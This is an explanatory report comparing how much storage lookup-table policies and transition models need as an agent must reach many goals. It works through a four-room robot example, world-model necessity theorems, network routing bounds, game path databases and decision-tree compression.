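# How lookup-table storage grows as an agent must succeed across many goals or environments

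## Lookup tables, transition models and why their sizes matter

A lookup table is a list that pairs every input with a stored output. In principle, a designer could make a machine act well by working out the right action for every situation in advance and storing the answers in a lookup table. The usual alternative is to store a description of how the surroundings respond to actions and have the machine use it to work out what to do. The two machines may behave identically, but they differ in how much they have to store, and the size of the difference depends on how many different things the machine must be able to do. Theorists of agency care about this difference because, according to several theorems, any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world, and the lookup table is the standard reason for doubting those theorems.

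### A robot in four rooms

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that repeatedly picks an action by a rule called its policy, and an external environment that responds to each action. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an action is one of the options open to the agent. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

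A robot moves around a building with four rooms in a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise. The state is the room it is in, so there are S = 4 states. It can go clockwise or anticlockwise, so there are A = 2 actions. Three of the four doors always open, but the door between rooms 4 and 1 sticks. Each push opens it with probability 1/4, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of environment a controlled Markov process. Such a process has states, actions and fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, but no built-in reward.

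A transition model stores those probabilities. For each of the eight pairs of room and action, it gives the probability that each of the four rooms comes next. That makes 32 numbers, of which 24 are free, because each group of four must add up to one. In general, there are S × A × (S − 1) free numbers.

Suppose the robot's goal is to reach room 4 in as few steps as possible on average. A policy table for this goal lists one action for each state. A Q-table lists the value of each action in each state, which here is the expected number of steps to room 4 if the robot takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Lower values are therefore better, whereas most of the literature counts reward, so higher values are better. All three fit side by side in one table, with the transition model in the second and third columns, the Q-table in the next two and the policy table in the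 last.

| Room | Clockwise leads to | Anticlockwise leads to | Steps, clockwise first | Steps, anticlockwise first | Stored action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | room 2 | room 4 with probability 1/4, else room 1 | 3 | 3.25 | clockwise |
| 2 | room 3 | room 1 | 2 | 4 | clockwise |
| 3 | room 4 | room 2 | 1 | 3 | clockwise |
| 4 | room 1 with probability 1/4, else room 4 | room 3 | – | – | none needed |

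The entry 3.25 is one step for pushing the sticky door, plus a three-in-four chance of still being in room 1 with three steps to go (1 + 0.75 × 3). The direct way to room 4 is therefore slightly worse than the long way round.

A robot with the policy table looks up "clockwise" and moves, but one with the transition model has to plan first. One common planning method, value iteration, estimates the number of steps remaining from each room, starting at zero and improving the estimates in repeated sweeps. For each room and action, a sweep averages the current estimates over the rooms that might come next and adds one step. It then keeps the smaller of the two results for each room. For room 1, the estimates are 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and 3, after which they stop changing. From the second sweep to the fourth, pushing at the sticky door looks like the better choice, so a planner that stopped after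 any of those sweeps would send the robot the wrong way. Finding the right action takes five sweeps, or thirty averages, compared with one lookup in the policy table.

The planner also needs space for the program that runs the sweeps, and some scratch memory while it runs. The program is the same length for every goal. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) state that an agent with a perfect model can act optimally by querying it for the outcome of each action, with the usual caveat about time ("tractability aside").

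With several goals the robot needs a goal-conditioned policy, which Richens and colleagues define as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The history matters when a goal has stages. Suppose the robot must visit room 2 and then room 4, and is now in room 3. It should go clockwise if it has already visited room 2 and turn back if it hasn't. A table indexed only by room can't store both actions, so the robot needs a table with separate rows for each stage of the goal. The crudest table has a row for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

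For a single goal, the policy table is much smaller than the transition model, with four one-bit entries against 24 probabilities. Four policy tables are enough for the four plain goals of reaching room 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each further goal in the goal family, the set of goals on which the agent must succeed, adds another table, while the transition model stays the same.

### What the theorems say, and why a table seems to refute them

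A necessity theorem is a proof that any agent performing well enough on some family of tasks must contain a certain kind of information or structure. Richens and colleagues proved the one that has drawn the most attention in this area. They showed that if an agent is competent at a rich enough family of multi-step goals in an environment, its policy determines that environment's transition probabilities to within a bounded error.

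*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work back to the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in this theorem is only a deterministic policy, which could assign the same action to every state, as the robot's table for room 4 does. Later work has loosened the conditions of the newer theorem. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average over the tasks and allows the agent to choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to random policies and to agents that see only part of the state.

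The robot with its four tables counts against all this. Anyone could fill in the tables by hand, and the robot would succeed at all four goals by reading them. Nothing inside it looks like a map of the building, and it stores no number for how badly the door sticks. Larger tables would work for larger families of goals.

### Two senses of "contains a world model"

Whether this refutes anything depends on what "contains" means, and the literature uses the word in two ways.

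In the behavioural sense, an agent contains a world model if someone could compute the transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour. The robot's tables meet this definition to a small degree. Suppose an observer knows the building's layout and knows that the tables are optimal, but doesn't know how often the sticky door opens. If each push works with probability p, getting through takes 1/p steps on average, and the long way round takes three. From the entry "clockwise" for room 1, the observer can therefore infer that p is at most one third. Other goals would set other thresholds, and the goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues set them for every transition probability. The inference depends on the robot acting well, because the same entry in a table filled at random would give no information about p.

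Harwood and colleagues measured how much information a single optimal policy provides about its environment. Their observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible sets of transition probabilities, then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function on states. If the reward function is not constant, the observer gains exactly S log A bits about the environment. With four states and two actions, that is four bits, which is also the size of the policy table. A table for one goal therefore carries some information about its environment, but far too little to determine the 24 real numbers that specify the transition probabilities. Harwood and colleagues add that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal model. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they also leave open whether the agent uses one to plan.

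In the stricter, structural sense, an agent contains a world model if one part of its machinery represents the transition probabilities and the rest uses that part. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, wants the world model and the search process to be separate subsystems, each interacting with the rest of the agent only through a definite interface. Wentworth gives "no credit" to results that show only behavioural equivalence, and counts the good regulator theorem among them.

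Only the planning robot has such a part, the stored probabilities. Suppose someone repairs the door so that it opens on half of all pushes. Once the new probability is written into the model, the planner pushes at the door when going from room 1 to room 4 or back, and does everything else as before. In the tables, two of the twelve entries that matter are now wrong. The tables don't show which two, so somebody has to solve the planning problem again to find them. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, run similar tests. As Richens and colleagues describe it, they look for a map from a network's internal activations to features of the state, then alter the represented feature and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

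Some cases are hard to classify under the structural sense. One commenter on Wentworth's post sketched an agent that repeatedly samples many candidate models and adjusts its plan slightly after each, without ever storing a best model or a distribution over models. Given more computation, it would reach the same plan as a planner that does store one of these, but its overall picture of the world would never be found in its memory. Definitions can also sound structural without being so. Nayebi counts as a predictive world model "any internal mechanism sufficient to determine" the relevant predictions, and a large enough table of correct answers would seem to qualify.

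A table is not a counterexample in the behavioural sense, because if it meets the goals that the theorem requires, anyone can compute the probabilities from its entries. It remains a counterexample in principle in the structural sense, where the main remaining objection is that nobody could store it. That objection depends on the table's size, so it holds for some goal families and fails for others, such as the robot's four goals.

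### The agent structure problem

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* presents the structural question as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Dovetail is Alex Altair's research group, and this version of the problem is his. Scott Garrabrant raised the idea in a short post in 2019, and Wentworth's version made it popular. Altair defines agent-like behaviour as steering things towards some target across a wide range of environments. The working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three components: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among the predicted outcomes.

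Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* starts from the observation that the same function can be computed in different ways, as with x + x and 2x, or quicksort and bubblesort. The difference begins to matter on inputs that nobody has tried. If the table-reading robot is asked to reach room 3 by way of room 1, its table has no row for the request, whereas the planner has all the information it needs. Dovetail is concerned about safety because it regards agents as the more dangerous kind of AI system, and a system with agent-like structure would keep behaving like an agent in situations that no test covered. If the conjecture is true, observers could bound how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, and those might be safer to build.

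Altair tries to make the conjecture precise by imagining that every possible policy is run in every environment of some class, and that only policies scoring above a threshold are kept. Giant lookup tables pass this filter, since for any policy that does well there is a table listing the same behaviour. (A defender of the conjecture can reply that something agent-like must have computed the entries, but then the structure is in the table's history rather than in the table.) Altair therefore adds a limit on the length of the policy's description. A table with a row for every sequence of observations is about the longest description a behaviour can have, so a tight enough limit excludes it, but a limit that is too tight also excludes genuine agents.

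This filter works only when the table is longer than the agent. For the robot with one goal, the table is shorter, so a limit on length would exclude the planner first. To use the filter, we therefore need to know how large the family of goals or environments must be before the table becomes longer than the agent.

Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes the same point about programs in general. A finite set of observations can show that a black box is computing a function rather than looking up answers only if the length of the program is also known, because a table grows with the number of cases it must cover and a program that computes the function does not. Harwood counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input with its output, even in compressed form, and searches through them. One reader objected that computing a function is, for most practical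 purposes, just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood replied that knowing how a program produces its outputs helps predict what it will do with other inputs. Another reader called the distinction somewhat arbitrary, because programs lie on a spectrum between computing and looking up. Harwood answered that one can point to the row for a particular input in a table, but not in a program that computes the function directly. This report uses the term "explicit table" in that sense, for a table with a stored entry for every case.

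An agent that does not store the explicit table may still lack a transition model, however, because a simpler rule can produce the same actions. All twelve of the robot's entries follow from one rule: go clockwise if the goal has a higher number than the room, and anticlockwise otherwise. This rule is shorter than the transition model and contains no probabilities. It is optimal for all four goals, but only while the door remains broken.

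## Bits for many policy tables against bits for one model

The number of goals at which separate policy tables together take more bits than one transition model depends on the size of each table and of the model.

### The sizes of tables and models

Each of the S entries in a policy table stores one of A actions, which takes log₂ A bits, the number of times A must be halved to reach 1. The whole table therefore takes S log₂ A bits. When A is not a power of two, reaching this size requires packing many entries into one long number. With five actions, for example, each entry takes about 2.32 bits if packed and three bits if stored separately.

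A Q-table, with b bits for each of its SA numbers, takes SAb bits.

A dense transition model, which allows any state to follow any other, takes SA(S − 1)b bits for its free probabilities. No finite b can store every probability exactly, but Richens and colleagues count any approximation with a bounded error as a world model, and 8 bits can store a number between 0 and 1 to within about 0.002. The planner gets the last probability in each group by subtracting the others from one, so with 20 states their rounding errors can add up to almost 0.04. The numbers in a Q-table only have to rank the actions correctly, which may take more or fewer bits. In room 1 of the robot's building, the two values were 3 and 3.25, and rounding them to whole steps would make them equal. Using the same b for models and Q-tables is therefore a simplification.

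If the environment is deterministic, each action in each state has exactly one outcome, so the model can store the next state instead of probabilities. Each entry takes log₂ S bits, and the whole model takes SA log₂ S bits.

Many environments lie between these extremes. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe an office robot that might reach the next location on 90% of its attempts and otherwise stay where it is. Each of its moves has two possible outcomes, however many locations the building has. If at most m states can follow each state-action pair, the model can list those m states with m − 1 probabilities, which takes SA(m log₂ S + (m − 1)b) bits. Setting m = 1 gives the deterministic formula. When m is close to S, the dense format is shorter. Boutilier and colleagues draw this kind of model as a diagram with an arrow for each possible transition. The diagram's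 size ranges from order S to order S², depending on the number of arrows.

### Break-even sizes

The break-even size is the number of goals at which separate tables take as many bits as one transition model. It equals the size of the model divided by the size of one table. In an environment with S = 20 states, A = 5 actions and b = 8 bits per number, a policy table takes 46 bits and a Q-table takes 800.

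| Transition model | Size in bits | Size in the example | Break-even, policy tables | Break-even, Q-tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | SA log₂ S | 432 | A log₂ S / log₂ A = 9.3 | (log₂ S) / b = 0.54 |
| Two possible next states | SA(2 log₂ S + b) | 1,664 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Dense | SA(S − 1)b | 15,200 | A(S − 1)b / log₂ A = 327 | S − 1 = 19 |

A single policy table is much shorter than the dense model because it leaves out nearly everything the model describes. For each state, the table has one 2.3-bit entry recording the best action, while the model has five groups of 19 probabilities, or 760 bits. Most of these probabilities concern actions the agent will never take when pursuing this goal, and others distinguish between outcomes that don't affect the choice.

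The break-even number of goals, at which the policy tables take as many bits as the model, depends heavily on the kind of environment. Against a dense model, it grows in proportion to the number of states S, so doubling S roughly doubles it. Against a deterministic model with A actions, doubling S adds only A / log₂ A goals, or about two when there are five actions. With five actions and a million states, 43 policy tables take as many bits as the deterministic model.

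Q-tables reach break-even much sooner than policy tables. In the dense case, a Q-table stores one b-bit number for each pair of state and action, and the model stores S − 1, so A and b cancel and break-even comes at S − 1 Q-tables. In the deterministic case, a Q-table for just one goal takes more space than the whole model whenever b is greater than log₂ S. With 8-bit values, this holds for every environment with fewer than 256 states.

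These figures leave out the planner's program. Suppose it takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. That is the size of 172 policy tables, so the break-even number of goals rises from 9 to about 182 in the deterministic case and from 327 to about 500 in the dense one. In an environment this small, the program is far longer than the deterministic model. But its length doesn't depend on S, so it matters less as the environment grows.

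Beyond the break-even size, the model is shorter than the tables, but the tables may still be easy to store. The 328 policy tables that just exceed the dense model take 1.9 kilobytes in total. Tables for a million goals, about the number of possible sets of target states among 20 states, would take 5.8 megabytes and fit on any phone. With a million states and five actions, however, one policy table takes 290 kilobytes and a dense model takes 5 terabytes, so it is the model that is hard to store. The objection that nobody could store the table depends on total size, whereas Altair's filter depends on the break-even size.

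### One goal for every state

The simplest goal family that grows with the environment has one goal for each state, that of reaching it. The number of goals K then equals S, and a full set of policy tables takes S² log₂ A bits. Each table's entry for its own goal state is unnecessary, but leaving it out saves almost nothing. The next table gives the total storage for this family in environments of three sizes, again with five actions and 8 bits per number.

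| What the agent stores | 20 states | 1,000 states | 1,000,000 states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S policy tables | 116 bytes | 290 kilobytes | 290 gigabytes |
| S Q-tables | 2 kilobytes | 5 megabytes | 5 terabytes |
| Deterministic model | 54 bytes | 6 kilobytes | 12 megabytes |
| Model with two possible next states | 208 bytes | 17 kilobytes | 30 megabytes |
| Dense model | 1.9 kilobytes | 5 megabytes | 5 terabytes |

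The policy tables for this family stay at about 6% of the dense model's size however many states there are, because both grow as S². The 6% is the ratio of log₂ A to Ab. The Q-tables are almost exactly the same size as the dense model, because they match it at S − 1 goals and the family has S goals.

The policy tables soon take more bits than a deterministic or sparse model, because the tables grow as S² while the model grows only slightly faster than S. With three or more actions, the tables are longer than a deterministic model as soon as there are more states than actions. At a million states, they are more than 20,000 times as long. Real buildings, road networks and game maps are sparse, since a move from one place leads to only a few others.

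*Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced an algorithm that learns a set of Q-tables for this family. Each entry is an expected number of steps, as in the robot's Q-table. The agent starts with arbitrary estimates and updates them without ever estimating transition probabilities. After each action, it finds the lowest estimate for the goal from the state it has reached, adds one step, and moves the old entry part of the way towards the result.

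The agent can learn something about every goal from a single move, because the new state may be closer to some goals and further from others. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* describes a version that updates the entries for all S goals after every move. This version learned to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed, but each update takes time proportional to SA, and the agent must store S²A numbers.

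In general, an agent that learns this way without a model saves no space, because even a dense model would have only S(S − 1)A numbers. In a sparse environment, it uses far more space than a model would. Kaelbling's test environment was a grid in which each move ended in the intended square or one of the squares next to it, each with probability 0.2. For each state and action, a sparse model of this grid stores the names of five possible next squares and four probabilities. With 1,000 squares and 8-bit numbers, that takes about 82 bits per state and action, compared with 8,000 bits for the distances to all 1,000 goals.

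Kaelbling reduced this storage by accepting some longer paths. The method chooses some states as landmarks and assigns every state to its nearest landmark. Each state then needs distances only to the other states in its own region and to the neighbouring landmarks, and a smaller table holds the distances between landmarks. An agent with a distant goal heads for the next landmark on the way, and changes its target as soon as it enters a new region. With the best number of landmarks, storage falls from the order of S²A to S^(4/3)A, which for a million states is a reduction by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. In ten runs of 20,000 steps, the agent with landmarks did better at first but ended up with somewhat longer paths than the agent with the full table. In *Multi-Value-Functions*, Moore, Baird and Kaelbling (1999) later made low memory use a main aim in building value functions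 for many goals.

### What routing tables must store

Routing in computer networks is the best-studied version of the same problem. A router sends each message through one of its links, depending on the message's destination. In the terms used here, routers are states, links are actions and destinations are goals, and the environment is deterministic. The only difference is that a policy table holds the actions for one goal in every state, while a routing table holds the actions for every goal in one state. Buhrman, Hoepman and Vitányi point out in *Space-Efficient Routing Tables for Almost All Networks and the Incompressibility Method* that a router with d links in a network of n nodes needs at most n log₂ d bits for its table. All the tables together then take at most n² log₂ d bits, which is S² log₂ A with n as S and d as A.

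Gavoille and Pérennès proved in *Memory Requirement for Routing in Distributed Networks* that, in the worst case, no way of storing shortest-path routes improves on this by more than a constant factor. For every d from 3 up to a fixed fraction of n, there is a network with at most d links per node in which a constant fraction of the routers each need memory of the order of n log d bits. Zinovyev (2022), in *Space-Stretch Tradeoff in Routing Revisited*, lists the result for d of the order of n as also holding when routes may be longer than the shortest path, as long as they are less than 5/3 times its length.

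All such results depend on who chooses the node names. Gavoille and Gengler (2001), in *Space-Efficiency for Routing Schemes of Stretch Factor Three*, give the example of a ring. If the designer can number the nodes in order around the ring, each router can follow a simple rule, much like the robot's rule of going clockwise towards higher numbers. If the numbers are arbitrary, a router may need on the order of n bits. Gavoille and Pérennès's bound holds even if the designer can shuffle the numbers 1 to n among the nodes and renumber the links at each router, but it does not cover longer names that contain extra information.

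Buhrman and colleagues studied almost all networks instead of the worst case. They used the fact that most networks have no description much shorter than a list of whether each pair of nodes is linked. If the routers in such a network had very small programs, those programs could be used to write a shorter description, which is impossible. The totals the researchers obtained vary greatly with the assumptions.

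| Names of nodes | Links | Length of routes | Total bits for almost all networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed | fixed numbers | shortest | about (n²/2) log₂ n |
| fixed | designer can renumber them | shortest | between n²/2 and 3n² |
| any names, counted as storage | routers know their neighbours | shortest | at most 6n (log₂ n)² |
| fixed | routers know their neighbours | up to 1.5 times the shortest | order of n log n |
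| fixed | routers know their neighbours | up to twice the shortest | order of n log log n |

The third row needs fewer bits because each destination's name includes part of the route to it. In almost all networks, any two nodes are at most two links apart, and a message from any other node can reach a given node through one of a short list of its neighbours. Each node's new name includes this list. A router looks for one of its own neighbours in the list and sends the message there, so it needs almost no table. For an agent, the equivalent would be for whoever sets the goal to supply directions for reaching it. The total includes the bits in the names, but an agent that received such names from outside would not have to store them.

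Another way to save space is to allow longer routes. If routes can be up to twice the shortest length, one router can store a full table while the others store only the way to that router. A message that isn't for a neighbour goes to that router first, taking at most two steps to get there and at most two more to reach its destination.

This doesn't work for every network. Gavoille and Gengler proved that for some networks of n nodes, the routers need at least n²/13 bits in total if every route is to be less than three times the shortest length, even if the designer can shuffle the names and renumber the links. In their networks, any route to a neighbour other than the direct link takes at least three steps. Each router must therefore send messages for its neighbours directly, so its program must contain most of the information about which nodes are its neighbours. Zinovyev found a much shorter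 proof of the quadratic bound and showed that any chosen fraction of the routers can be made to need memory proportional to n. But if routes can be as long as three times the shortest length, a total of the order of n^(3/2) bits is enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

Gavoille and Gengler add up the lengths of separate programs, one for each router, and no router can read another's memory. An agent has a single memory that it can use in every state, so these bounds may not apply to it directly. In Gavoille and Gengler's networks, and in almost all networks, the agent's storage still grows quadratically, because there are so many links that a map of the network also takes on the order of n² bits. When each node has few links, a map takes far fewer bits, so the single memory can be much smaller than the separate programs combined.

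In a network with 1,000 nodes and three links at each, plain tables take about 1,585 bits per router, or 1.6 million bits in total. A map that lists where each link leads takes 30,000 bits. Giving every router its own copy of the map would take 30 million bits, so separate routers need less memory with tables. A single agent needs only one copy of the map and can work out all the tables from it with a short search program. The bound of Gavoille and Pérennès, which is quadratic even for networks with three links per node, therefore does not apply to the agent's total memory. It does apply to an agent that must keep a separate, self-contained program for each state. How far an agent could compress the whole collection of tables while still looking up its actions is a separate question.

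### Compressed path databases

Game programmers have built full sets of policy tables for maps with hundreds of thousands of states. Video game characters constantly need routes from one place to another, and searching the map for each route takes time. Botea (2011), in *Ultra-Fast Optimal Pathfinding without Runtime Search*, avoids the search by precomputing the first move of a shortest path from every place to every other.

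Botea tested this on 120 maps from the game *Baldur's Gate*. The largest had 51,586 accessible tiles, with up to eight moves from each. Botea puts the uncompressed table for that map at about 2 gigabytes. The formula S² log₂ A gives half of that, because each record in Botea's uncompressed format holds the moves for both directions between two tiles, so every move appears twice.

The compression works because, on real maps, the best routes from one place to destinations near each other often start with the same move. From a street corner in Montreal, the first turn is probably the same for every address in San Diego. For each starting tile, Botea's program divides the map into rectangles so that all destinations inside a rectangle share a first move. It stores only the corners of each rectangle and that move. If two first moves are equally good, the program chooses the one that makes the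 borders between regions straighter, because straight borders need fewer rectangles. The largest map needed about 5 million rectangles, or roughly 97 for each starting tile. These took 100 megabytes in a simple format and would take 25 megabytes in a tighter one.

Even compressed to 25 megabytes, the database is about 2,000 times larger than the map. On a grid, the effect of a move follows from the position of the tiles, so a planner needs to know only which tiles are open. The maps measure at most 320 by 320 tiles, so one bit per tile comes to less than 13 kilobytes. In return for the extra storage, finding moves with the database was up to 700 times faster than with A*, a standard search algorithm, averaged over paths of similar length. Computing the database took about 40 minutes for the largest map and less than 8 minutes for each of the others.

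Strasser, Botea and Harabor (2015) improved the compression in *Compressing Optimal Paths with Run Length Encoding*. Their program numbers the places on a map so that nearby places get nearby numbers. For each starting place, it then lists the first move toward each destination, in order of the destinations' numbers. The same move often repeats for long stretches of the list, so the program stores only the move and where each stretch begins. It also removes repetition between the lists for different starting places. The table below gives the results for two large game maps, with 4 bits per move in the uncompressed version. The last column gives the size of a plain deterministic model, which lists where each move leads.

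| Map | Places | Uncompressed tables | Compressed tables | List of moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Dragon Age: Origins* | 137,000 | 9.4 gigabytes | 39 megabytes | about 2 megabytes |
| *StarCraft* | 754,000 | 284 gigabytes | 576 megabytes | about 14 megabytes |

The *StarCraft* map has 5.5 times as many places as the other map. Its uncompressed tables are 30 times as large and its compressed tables 15 times as large, while the list of moves grows only about sixfold. The compressed tables fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory, but on these two maps they still grow faster than the model. Strasser and colleagues proved that choosing the numbering that gives the smallest compressed database is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, although a simple numbering is optimal for maps shaped like trees.

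Databases can be smaller if lookups can take longer. Strasser and colleagues also tested hub labelling, which stores the distances from each place to a few well-chosen hubs and finds a route by looking for the best hub that the start and the destination share. For the *StarCraft* map, a heavily compressed version took 135 megabytes instead of 576, but needed 9.4 microseconds to find a move instead of less than 0.2.

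The same trade-off appeared in a 2014 competition for route-finding programs. The fastest entry was one of the path databases by Strasser and colleagues, which produced a complete shortest path in 145 microseconds on average. It occupied 28 gigabytes for the 132 test maps and took about eight days to compute. A search program that stored only 20 megabytes of precomputed data also found shortest paths, but took about 14,500 microseconds for each. The database was therefore 100 times faster but used 1,400 times as much space. A third program stored shortcuts across the map and searched only a small part of it for each route, using 2.4 gigabytes and taking 362 microseconds.

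## How far a collection of tables can be compressed

The path databases shrank the tables for large game maps by a factor of several hundred, and better compression might shrink them further. But a compressed table must keep all the information its entries carry about the environment, or some entries will be wrong. The amount of that information is therefore a lower limit on the table's size. For a single goal, the limit is known exactly under one assumption about which environments are likely.

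### The information in one optimal table

For one goal, the limit is S log₂ A bits, which Harwood and colleagues derived for a uniform distribution over environments. They divide the space of possible environments into A^S regions, one for each possible policy table, according to which table is optimal, and show that the regions have equal volume. Learning the optimal table therefore narrows the space to 1/A^S of its original volume, which gives log₂ A^S = S log₂ A bits of information about the environment.

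The volumes are equal because any building where one table is optimal can be rewired into a building where another table is optimal. Suppose the robot has two buttons in each room, and the wires behind them are swapped in every room where the two tables disagree. In the rewired building, the second table moves the robot with the same probabilities and earns the same reward as the first table did in the original. If the first table was optimal before the rewiring, the second is therefore optimal after it. Rewiring only exchanges some of the transition probabilities, so it doesn't change a region's volume. Doing it twice restores the original building, so the two regions match point for point. The same argument works for any pair of tables.

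The regions must also not overlap, as they would if many environments had two optimal tables. Harwood and colleagues treat the difference in value between two tables as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. One environment where the two values differ rules out the first possibility. In their example, every action in every state leads to a random state, except that in one state where the tables disagree, the first table's action leads straight to the state with the highest reward. The first table therefore earns more than the second.

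The proof covers discounted reward, average reward and, with a minor condition on the starting state, reward over a fixed number of steps. It applies only to deterministic, memoryless policies that are exactly optimal, and it excludes goals that require particular actions. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a nearly optimal policy reveals.

### Shorter tables in structured environments

Any prior that stays the same when the actions in a single state are relabeled can replace the uniform prior. Under a prior without this symmetry, one table carries at most S log₂ A bits, because there are only A^S possible tables, and it may carry far fewer.

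The symmetry is a strong assumption, because it means that learning which button moves the robot clockwise in room 1 doesn't help predict which button does so in room 2. Most real controls work the same way everywhere. Suppose the observer knows that the rooms form a ring, that "clockwise" means clockwise in every room, and that a push at a door either opens it or leaves the robot where it is. Only the stickiness of the doors is unknown. The robot should then pick one direction and never turn back. If the goal is the room with the highest number, the best table has "anticlockwise" for every room up to some point and "clockwise" for the rest, whichever doors stick. In a ring of 100 rooms, 99 entries matter, so there are 2⁹⁹ possible tables, but apart from ties only 100 of them are ever optimal, and identifying one of those takes less than seven bits.

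Engineers exploit such regularities by replacing tables with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. In the simplest example, from *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes via Decision-Tree Learning* (2024), a table with 2k + 3 entries reduces to a single question for any k, namely whether x is greater than zero. The action is b if it is and a otherwise.

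Trees become much smaller if the policy only has to be nearly optimal. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) describe a slippery maze whose best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs up to four questions per decision. A policy that needs at most two questions takes 13.3 steps. For a model with 1.5 million states, they cut an existing tree from 236 questions to 22 and lost less than 1% of performance. A plain policy table for that model would take about 190 kilobytes even if there were only two actions.

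In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) distinguish reductions in size that preserve performance from those that lower it. In their example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and has a 10% chance of sliding south on each move. The optimal policy has dozens of entries, and an exact decision tree for it has 33 nodes, counting both questions and actions. Leaving out states that the robot never reaches, along with similar simplifications, reduces the tree to 21 nodes without lowering performance. If the chance of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

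On nearly half of the benchmark problems, a tolerance of 0.01 was enough to replace the whole tree with the same action in every state. An observer could learn almost nothing about the environment from such a policy. Even an exactly optimal policy can be simple when the environment is complicated. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) gives an extreme hypothetical case, in which the environment produces a stream of observations with no pattern but gives the highest reward for copying each one.

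### Many tables from one model

An agent with a separate table for each of K goals stores KS log₂ A bits, however similar the tables are. But the transition model and the goals determine the optimal tables, apart from ties, so a program could store the model, a list of the goals and a planner, and regenerate every table from them.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a collection of optimal tables, it is at most the complexity of the model plus that of the list of goals, plus a constant for the planner and for marking where each part ends. *Jelly Bean World* (2020) briefly proves the version for a single policy. The proof uses an algorithm that goes through all possible futures up to a distant time and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Only the subroutine that simulates the environment is specific to that environment,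 so the shortest description of the optimal policy is at most a constant longer than that of the environment.

When several actions are equally good, a fixed rule must decide between them, such as always choosing the first. Suppose instead that both buttons in every room do the same thing and the designer fills in each table entry by tossing a coin. Every table would be optimal, but no model could reproduce the coin tosses, so the shortest description would grow with every table added.

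In the earlier example with 20 states and five actions, the dense model and the planner together take about 23,200 bits. An agent can use them to regenerate the 5.8 megabytes of policy tables for all possible sets of target states, a compression factor of about 2,000. The list of goals adds almost nothing here, because a short program can list all the sets. If the goals follow no pattern, naming each set takes 20 bits, compared with 46 for its table, so the description still grows in proportion to K. An agent that receives its goal from outside doesn't need to store the list.

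An agent with a description of this kind must plan before it can act, so the description is no longer a set of tables. Converting it back into a form that gives quick answers may take much more space. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares how complex a function must be to represent a model, a policy or a value function directly. It builds on earlier results in which optimal value functions were more complex than the underlying model, and adds policies to the comparison.

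An agent can also save space without planning if one table serves many tasks. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Policies Grow on Trees* for tasks that differ in environment rather than goal. In their example, a robot carries coffee to a desk in a room where the position of a chair varies. One route works whenever the chair is in the upper left of the room and another whenever it is on the right, so the robot needs one table per route instead of one per chair position. On one benchmark, 246 policies covered 94 million environments. This was possible because the environments were similar and each policy only had to reach the target with a required probability.

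Once a collection of exact Q-tables determines the transition probabilities, any further Q-table is redundant because it can be calculated from those probabilities. Each Q-table entry gives an equation for them. For instance, the robot's two values for room 1 were 3 and 3.25. If the sticky door opens with probability p, then 3.25 = 1 + 3(1 − p), so p = 1/4. With one goal for each state, every state-action pair appears in the S − 1 Q-tables whose goal is a different state, which gives S − 1 equations for S − 1 unknown probabilities. Unless some of these equations coincide, the Q-tables determine the whole model.

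### A limit that needs no rounding

Policy tables are harder to analyse because they record only which action is best. Tables computed from a model can't contain more information about the environment than the model does, because a calculation can't add information that its input lacked. But exact probabilities can have infinitely many digits, so this limit can be infinite. Rounding the model to 8 bits per number makes the limit finite, but where two actions are almost equally good, a table computed from the rounded model may list the wrong one.

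If only N different collections of tables can occur, log₂ N bits are enough to identify which one it is, so the tables can't carry more information than that. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) describes the geometry behind this count. The optimal policy changes with the environment's parameters, so each of the K goals divides the parameter space into its own set of regions, with one optimal policy per region. Overlaying these divisions produces smaller regions where all K tables stay the same.

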